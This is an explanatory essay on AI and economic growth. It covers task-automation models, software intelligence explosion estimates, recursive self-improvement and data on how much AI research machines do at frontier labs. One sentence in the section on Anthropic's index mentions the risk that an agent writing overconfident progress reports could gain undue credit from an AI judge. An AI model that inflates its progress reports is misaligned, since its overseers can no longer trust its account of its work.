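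Now suppose machines take over 20 tasks every year, however many are left. Growth again starts at about 4%. When only 100 tasks remain, 20 is a fifth of them, and output per worker would rise by 56% that year. The kitchen example sped up late for the same reason. Whether gradual automation ends in an acceleration therefore depends on whether machines take over fewer tasks per year as fewer remain.

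In this model, an explosion requires machines to do everything, including finding new ideas. Until then, the hardest tasks limit growth. Once machines do everything, output is proportional to their number and quality. If machines worth $100 produce $50 of output a year, and their owners invest a fifth of that and lose $5 to wear, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year. If new ideas double what each machine produces, the stock grows by 15% a year, and after another doubling by 35%. The growth rate keeps rising because no slow human task is left to hold it back.

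### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti apply the same kind of model to American data. In their model, a firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing on the day of the switch. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the person mostly doesn't. If they are right, this helps explain why the handover of a single task looks so uneventful. But they assume that machines improve smoothly. A machine that goes from useless to reliable between two versions can be far cheaper than the person on the day it becomes usable.

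To measure those later gains, they needed to know how many tasks machines did in each decade. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business as a whole in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The number of tasks left to humans therefore fell by about 1.7% a year, which is close to the steady pattern in the older model.

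They then estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Finally, they imagined that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. By 2023, this would have eliminated at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

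These figures are still changing. In February, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarized an earlier version that attributed about half of past growth to automation and put the gap between machines and people at 5 points a year. The version of 29 March, which gives the 87%, has a note on its first page warning that the numbers may change.

The estimates from ChatGPT are the weakest part. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the method would show only that machines improved by at least 0.1 points a year more than people, which is almost nothing. The actual gap could still be large. The lists also include only tasks that existed in 1950, so they leave out the new work that Kelly expected people to keep inventing.

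### The paths to 2060 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti model future automation as a feedback loop in which machines help produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They simulate two cases, both with an *s* of 0.3. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have since 1950. In the second, they all improve as quickly as machines have in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

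In the first case, growth rises so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%. For the next 75 years, it makes little difference to growth whether machines will eventually do everything or people will keep 3% of tasks forever. After that, growth heads towards an explosion if machines do everything. If people keep 3% of tasks, it falls back towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

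In the second case, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can do every task. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result only shows where the model stops being useful. Jones (2026) showed newer paths in a talk on 1 May, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The slow case had changed little, but growth in the fast case now reached 13%. Both versions of the fast case start at more than 4% growth, about twice the actual rate, so they describe an economy that has already left its historical growth path.

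Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in a single number that, like Yudkowsky's *k*, leads to an explosion only if it is above 1. They get 0.95 for the slow case and about 2 for the fast one. Even at 0.95, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though it takes many decades to get close. Their approximate formula puts the boundary at machines taking over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks a year, and the estimated past rate is 1.7%. A small error in ChatGPT's history of automation would therefore be enough to move the slow case across the boundary, although its first few decades would look much the same.

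### What the critics dispute

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it fits AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, if electricians were the last thing holding back the economy, a firm that automated their work would earn a fortune, so inventors would concentrate on it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) similarly models an economy in which, when tasks complement each other, more capital flows to the tasks for which machines have the least data, and machines eventually take over all of them. This is a good objection, but strong incentives don't guarantee a quick solution, as the long-standing demand for a machine that folds laundry shows.

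Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their number could grow much faster than the human workforce. The model already lets machines fully replace people at any task the machines can do, so digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or could multiply faster than ordinary equipment. His point that AI can help people with the tasks they keep may be more important. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at a given task by 0.5% a year, a figure they admit they chose by introspection. If AI made electricians 3% faster each year without replacing them, their work would hold growth back less.

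The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the model's speed of automation. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. He points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from machines that can learn many tasks. He still expects weak links after 2030, such as energy, but he expects few of them to be human.

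He bases this largely on METR's chart and similar benchmarks, and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. That claim needs separate evidence, since METR's tasks are all done on a computer and progress has been uneven even on those. He also attributes nearly all of the slow growth in the model to the elasticity. But Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity in both of their cases, and faster machines alone account for the difference between them. He and Jones still largely agree on his main point. Jones writes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, and the two disagree about when that will happen.

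*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which output can explode even with bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Estimates for the next decade also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite one forecast that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply that puts the figure at 0.7. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how soon it will arrive. A better forecast of machine ability would therefore not settle how AI will affect growth.

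### If machines can do every essential task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead assumes that people have learned how to do all valuable work with computers, given enough of them, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price soars if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay the same size while everything else grows.

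Restrepo finds that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Suppose computers did the accounting and people grew all the food. Accounting would expand with every new data centre while the harvest stayed the same, so food would become more and more valuable until it was worth using computers to grow it. People might keep some supplementary work, but that would not slow the economy down. Jones and Tonetti's formula, by contrast, makes every task a bottleneck. They list professional sport among the tasks that people may keep for decades, but an economy could surely double in size without twice as much professional sport.

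Once machines do the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If they also do the science, output grows faster, at the growth rate of computing power multiplied by 1 + 1/*β*, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With computing power growing by 20% a year and *β* at 2, output grows by 30% a year. That is far above any growth rate on record, but it stays constant, so there is no explosion. This result depends partly on Restrepo's choice to take the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy built data centres faster, growth could speed up again.

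In his account, the transition can be gradual or sudden depending on what is scarce, but the economy ends up in the same place. If computing power is scarce, machines take over a task only when it becomes worth the cost, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but methods are scarce, machines take over a task as soon as somebody finds out how. Employment in that task then drops at once, and a worker's wage drops when machines take over the last task in her field.

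Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If their total power doubled every year, they would take 16 to 23 years to match eight billion brains. This favours the smooth transition. However, the estimate of total computing power dates from 2023, and automating a single task, such as reading invoices, doesn't require as much computing power as a whole brain.

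In their published *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year around 2000, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Rare minerals and other materials, which computing can't produce, could also become bottlenecks.

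Thompson and colleagues expect a mixed transition, in which scarce computing power delays the automation of some tasks and a lack of methods delays others. They also cite a study of work that computer vision can already do, such as inspecting goods. Even if the cost of automating this work halved every year, people would still be cheaper for some of it for decades. But one of their reasons for expecting slow progress now looks weaker. They cited AI's score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2 less than a year before the steep rise in scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3.

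### More code, slightly more software

Software development is a good place to look for weak links because AI has sped up writing code far more than the other tasks. In a July 2026 study, He and colleagues report that the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, doubled. Another person usually has to review each change before it goes in, so doubling the proposals doubles the reviewers' reading unless they read less carefully or let a machine do it.

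In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. The weak-link model can reproduce this gap if *s* is 0.5, coding accounts for 36% of the cost of a release, and everything else stays fixed. Unlimited code would then raise releases by at most 56%.

This calculation shows that the figures are compatible with weak links, but there are other possible explanations. Programmers with AI may write longer code for the same result, or split their work into more pieces. Some of the extra code may also be for unfinished projects, in which case releases will catch up. If releases don't catch up, and machines also learn to review and test code, we would have one of the first chances to see what happens when a whole trade loses its weak links. Research also has weak links, and they matter more for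 how fast other fields advance.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised 2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs of a coming explosion in growth would appear in national statistics. He thought the key question was how easily information and computing can replace other inputs, which is again a question about elasticity. He tested for signs such as faster productivity growth and increases in capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output and the share for information technology. He concluded that the singularity was not near, partly because productivity growth was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an online forum, takes his conclusion to mean that it will not come before 2100.

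Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now keeps these tests up to date, using fixed rules to decide whether each indicator points to a takeoff. The researchers track several indicators so that their conclusion doesn't depend on any single one, and they warn that even if all of them were positive, this would not prove that an explosion was coming.

The data that Jones and Tonetti use are mixed evidence of an approaching singularity. Capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as Nordhaus would expect before a singularity. But the share going to information technology fell over the same period, when he would expect it to rise.

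These tests may also give little warning. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people always keep some tasks, but a shrinking share of them. Growth accelerates for decades while capital's share of income stays at around 36%, so a test based on a rise in that share would miss the acceleration. In their slow case, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything, so an economist in 2080 could not tell from growth alone whether full automation was coming.

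## Does automating AI research end the gradual pattern?

Automating AI research would hardly change national employment figures, because few people do that work. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an online essay, puts the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory in the single-digit thousands. But machines that do AI research could speed up the automation of everybody else's work. Suppose AI improves enough each year for firms to hand over ten more kinds of task. If research then went twice as fast, the next ten might take six months. At that pace, a century of handovers would take fifty years, or far fewer if research kept speeding up.

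I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas as well as giving the machines more capacity for research. Self-improvement sustains itself only if each 1% of progress adds at least as much research capacity as the next 1% requires.

### Three rounds above and below the line

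Davidson, who built Open Philanthropy's takeoff model, later studied this race with Daniel Eth. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a toy model in which machines already do all AI research and the number of chips never grows. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Each time their papers double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

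| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the one before, but the workforce has only doubled, so the doubling takes 50% longer. In the explosion, each doubling needs 50% more papers and takes 75% as long as the one before. The first takes 2 months, so all the doublings fit into 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would have to slow real software down before then.

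Eth and Davidson describe the race with a returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The dividing line follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of software requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are now at work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long.

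When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. The fizzle in the table has an *r* of about 0.63, and the explosion about 1.7.

If *r* is below 1, progress slows down over time, but it can still be fast. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after machines take over all the research takes 30 days. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better within a year. Eth and Davidson think the best systems improve very roughly this fast today, with the help of ever more chips. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, but the explosion can take many years. For example, it takes 16 years if *r* is 1.1 and the first doubling takes a year.

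### Estimates from past software

Researchers can estimate *r* before machines do all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, using the number of people who published on it as a measure of effort. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. It got 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

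Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures by judgement. They first raised them to between 1 and 4, because the estimates leave out some gains, such as new abilities and better tools around a model. They then lowered them to between 0.5 and 2, because software improved in the past while computing power was growing, but their scenario assumes no new chips.

That range covers very different futures. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.5, software doubles three times in seven months and needs another eight months for the fourth. If *r* is 2, it goes to infinity in less than three and a half months. Eth and Davidson were reluctant to give a number, but they put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models the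 process in more detail but draws heavily on the same estimates as the first paper, so it adds little independent evidence that *r* is above 1.

The number of AI researchers may also matter less than the number of chips on which they can test their ideas. Eth and Davidson expect a laboratory able to train a leading system to soon be able to run millions of copies of it. The first copies may need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. Running them would also use chips that their experiments need. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models it had trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Nobody knows whether this would work for most ideas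 that AI researchers might want to test.

Training a new system takes months too. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months no matter how many runs there are. However, a laboratory that uses some of the gain from better algorithms to shorten its training runs has less left for making its systems more capable.

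### Is the loop strong enough now?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once machines do all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback loop is while people still do much of that research. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI helps to improve AI, and others only when AI builds its successor unaided. Cunningham and colleagues look instead for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing.

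They multiply three links together, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. How much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
2. How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. They found almost no usable evidence and left it open.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They get about 6.5 from Epoch's data.

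The second link must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

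Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain in productivity was about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

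By this estimate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, which raises research effort by nearly half at 9% a point. If the first link is 1, effort has to double to keep up the pace, so the next doubling would take about a third longer if nothing else changed. This is close to the fizzle with an *r* of 0.7. AI progress has not slowed like this, because companies keep adding researchers and chips.

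The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a survey of technical workers that puts gains at only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Research also speeds up by less than engineers do, because much of it involves running experiments on expensive chips.

Other assumptions make the loop look stronger. One estimate in the paper is that AI algorithms as a whole become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still triples, the first link rises to about 2.1 and the second needs to be only 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points made no difference to engineers and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight brought a gain of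 19%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point is rising. In a July note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging whether the loop has closed.

The third link could also weaken if companies stopped adding chips. Some new algorithms greatly outperform older ones only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help until they have caught up with the available computing power, after which further research, even by machines, brings no gain until somebody builds more data centres.

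### Faster at some things

A loop above 1 might still speed up only part of AI research. Suppose a laboratory spends half its computing power on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. If AI reduces the computing power needed for the first process to zero, training needs half as much as before, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, if a program already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, research can at most double its performance.

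The abilities that improve fastest may be of little use outside AI research. AI research needs programs that can make other programs run better, and a computer can often check within minutes whether they have succeeded. Results in nursing and plumbing can't be checked so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The loop can sustain itself even if only the narrow abilities improve. The researchers consider this kind of acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics and slow progress in messier work.

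In that case, AI could improve explosively in laboratories while the rest of the economy automated its tasks at much the same pace as before. But narrow research might also discover something widely useful. For example, a system optimizing only for benchmark scores could find a way for AI to learn a new job from a few examples, and AI would then take over jobs such as plumbing sooner than expected.

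There is also a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make AI better still. This loop doesn't require machines to do any research, but it does require customers and someone to build the data centres.

### Who does the research in the laboratories

Outsiders can't see how much AI research machines already do, so most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a step-by-step handover within the company. Until 2023, people wrote its code. They then began to copy short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. This looks like the gradual change that gradualists describe, but it happened over only about five years.

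In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at the "leads" level, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

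According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* had forecast effective workforces of tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The number of agents fits the first part of that forecast, but an agent may do far less than an employee.

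The rise from under 1% to 26% may overstate how much Claude improved, because "leads" is a threshold. If Claude was just short of it on many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to pass it on all of them. The index also measures use, which is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. If human time were the only limit, and Claude had done its 26% without supervision, Anthropic's researchers would have got through 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much work. Claude also saves time on tasks where it only collaborates, but the index doesn't measure how much.

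Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-made work is risky. A model may give too much credit to an agent that writes confident progress reports. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

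OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Yet people had needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's researchers have started to use agents more. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company's report in which the median researcher's spending on agents rises from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Most of the rise came within a few weeks, and Willison guesses that this was when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, one new model led to a sudden change in use. The chart doesn't show what the spending achieved.

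### Has AI progress sped up to match?

So far, AI progress has sped up much less than the use of AI in research has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in September the company said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 is compatible with this because it is just under twofold. A speed-up of that size would not prove that AI is accelerating its own development, because better training methods or extra spending could have the same effect.

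Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing that AI has improved much less at real research tasks than on benchmarks, which supports the same conclusion. When one part of research speeds up, work piles up elsewhere. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to the news site The Decoder.

Agents may also complete the engineering without reaching a sound conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In both case studies, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. Still, their experience with the problem put them in a good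 position to spot a bad answer.

METR ran a test that depends less on opinion. It used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Successive improvements, 82 in all, had made training 33 times faster, and AI agents had made only small contributions by then. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% of speed-up, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models work independently on a highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 to spend. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, that sum would pay for about 67 hours of human work, enough for a speed-up of roughly 4%.

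Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps people pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. On this account, a new agent brings a burst of progress that ends when it has found all the improvements it can, leaving people only the harder ones. A more capable agent can find more, but anyone extrapolating from its early results would overestimate how fast it will continue to make progress.

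These findings suggest that AI research was still following the gradual pattern in the summer of 2026, though faster than most trades. They are weaker evidence about 2027. A laboratory that has automated most of its work, but not review and judgement, may benefit little until machines can do those too, at which point the benefit could be large and sudden.

### What each side expects next

Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, which the company thinks is unlikely. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient but people still choose its direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI builds its own successors without human help. Anthropic says it is on the second path for now.

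People who think the loop will take off would expect machines to take over code review and the choice of experiments soon, because laboratories have strong reason to automate whatever slows them down. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its successor by itself. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, is more tentative. It reports that, by some extrapolations, AI would be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

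Gradualists would expect AI to lead a growing share of research without a similar rise in the pace of progress. They would also expect the largest gains where a computer can check the answer, with judgement and the supply of chips holding back the rest. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster (somebody with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) put it at 8%. These forecasts are compatible with Clark's, because AI could build its own successor in 2028 and, if *r* were below 1, each successor after that would take longer than the last.

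The two sides disagree most clearly about what would happen if a laboratory's staff and computing power grew only at their usual rates. If automated research is making AI progress self-accelerating, equal gains in ability should arrive at shorter and shorter intervals; otherwise, the intervals should stay about the same or lengthen after each burst of progress. Benchmarks alone can't settle this, because a company can also speed up progress by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

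## Does some work stay human?

If machines keep taking over tasks, they may eventually do all of them, or people may keep finding new ones so that machines never do everything. Both outcomes fit the gradualist account. Kelly expected people to go on inventing jobs forever. Economic data give some idea of how much new work has appeared so far.

### Displacement and reinstatement

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe two opposing effects on the demand for workers. Automation has a displacement effect because machines take over tasks that people used to do. New tasks that people do better than machines have a reinstatement effect because they give people a larger part in production again. Workers' share of income falls when displacement is the stronger effect and rises when reinstatement is.

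The boundary between human and machine work could keep moving without people ever running out of tasks. Suppose all tasks are the same size, the total number grows by 2% a year, and people do every new task at first. People's share of all tasks then settles at a half if machines take over 2% of the human tasks each year, and at a sixth if they take over 10%. In general, the share settles at *g*/(*g* + *a*), where *g* is the yearly growth in tasks and *a* is the share of human tasks that machines take over each year. Once the share has settled, the number of human tasks grows by 2% a year in both cases.

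In the United States, the balance seems to have shifted towards displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred displacement and reinstatement from data on whole industries. Identifying the new work itself requires a list of jobs going back decades, which the US Census Bureau has kept.

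### Jobs that were not on the list in 1940

The census asks people to describe their occupation in their own words, and clerks look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 job titles. When clerks keep seeing a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index to find the titles added between 1940 and 2018. It tries to exclude rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when the index already had "software developer".

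"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added to the Census Bureau's occupation index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. New titles included airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970 and artificial intelligence specialist in 2000.

People already did some of this work in 1940. Restaurants employed sommeliers long before "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010. Many of the new titles describe a speciality within older work, such as fitting solar panels within the electrical trade.

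The 60% is also an estimate, because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. If a quarter of the titles in an occupation are new, Autor and colleagues assume that a quarter of its workers hold them. They checked this against the 1940 census, for which people's original answers are available. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers holding them, but the number rose less than proportionally, so the method may overstate new work. The Bureau also often leaves old titles that nobody uses any more in the index, which causes the opposite error by making the share of new titles look smaller.

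Autor and colleagues then used the text of patents to find out where new work comes from. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled a description of what workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled a description of what an occupation produces. Augmentation here means technology that makes the product of human work more useful or varied. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation of laundry work, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation of nail technicians' work.

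Augmentation led to new job titles and more employment in the occupations it affected, while automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. This suggests that automating an occupation doesn't create new work within it, though the money customers save may still pay for new jobs elsewhere.

The kind of new work has also changed. Before 1980, much of it was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller part in low-paid services. A factory worker without a degree who loses his job today is therefore more likely to find new work in personal care than in another skilled trade. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation has raised it no more than before. They caution that their measures are too rough to settle this.

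### Machines could take the new tasks too

This history may be a poor guide if machines can take over new tasks as soon as they appear. The census only lists work that people do. If machines do a new task from the start, as they did with searching the whole web, it adds no job title to the index. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure such tasks. The 60% is therefore the share of human work that is new, and doesn't include new work done only by machines.

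A machine that could learn any job from instructions would remove people's head start on new tasks. In the calculation above, with machines taking over 10% of human tasks a year, people's share settles at a sixth if they get every new task and at a twelfth if they get half. If they get none, their share shrinks towards zero, no matter how many new tasks appear.

People could also keep getting new tasks but earn less from them. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that new work offsets automation partly because it requires expertise that few people have yet, so employers pay more for it. If an AI system could learn the same skill and run in thousands of copies, the skill would not be scarce for long.

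That study's data end in 2023, before AI agents were common, so they can't show whether this has begun. New work was already not fully offsetting automation and whatever else was reducing workers' share of income. According to Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026), that share has fallen by 10% in the United States since the early 2000s.

### Susskind's three limits

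The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would be left if machines could do every useful task better than people. He thinks some would remain because of comparative advantage, because customers may prefer a person, and because people may consider it wrong to use a machine.

To explain comparative advantage, he imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, even if machines were better than people in both laboratories and laundries, they might be more valuable in laboratories, so people would go on folding shirts.

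But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages that people can live on. Suppose a robot folds 20 shirts an hour and a person folds four. If a laundry can rent the robot for $10 an hour, it will pay a person at most $2. If the rent falls to $1, it will pay at most 20 cents. Susskind accepts this objection, and in some of his own models wages fall to zero as people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. In Restrepo's model, people may also keep some supplementary work, such as hospitality, without getting any richer as the economy grows.

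Preferences could protect jobs in which customers want the person as well as the result. Susskind says people admire a hand-tailored suit partly because a person made it, and would rather watch athletes race than robots. A dying person may want the company of someone who can feel for them, and no machine is known to feel anything.

Tastes can change, however, and few people would keep a preference no matter what they gave up for it. A patient who wants a human doctor to make the diagnosis may reconsider if a machine finds twice as many tumours. Susskind also warns against mistaking the usual way of doing something for what customers value. Many accountants' clients, for example, only wanted a completed tax return, not a personal touch, and were happy to use software. Even a lasting preference for human work may support few jobs, since a hundred million viewers can watch the same eight sprinters.

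Moral limits apply where people think a human *ought* to do the work. For example, some philosophers argue that only a person can take responsibility for a prison sentence, or that defendants deserve the judgement of a fellow human. Susskind also includes the work of making AI act in line with human values, although OpenAI has planned to have AI do part of that research.

How long a moral limit lasts depends on the reason for it. If people want human judges because humans are fairer, that reason disappears once machines are fairer. People who think a machine should never sentence anyone, whatever the results, would still have reason to object, though Susskind suspects that even they would waver if the difference in results were large enough. Even where a rule requires a human judge, the judge's part could shrink to signing a hundred machine-written sentences a day.

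### What the public would hand over

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections of principle from doubts about performance. For their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, they surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated ten chosen at random, so each occupation received about 25 ratings.

Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) report in *Morally Repugnant AI?* that the questions began "Given current capabilities" and asked whether AI should assist workers with the core tasks of a job or fully automate them. Participants then imagined AI that could outperform people at the same tasks for much less money, and rated their support again.

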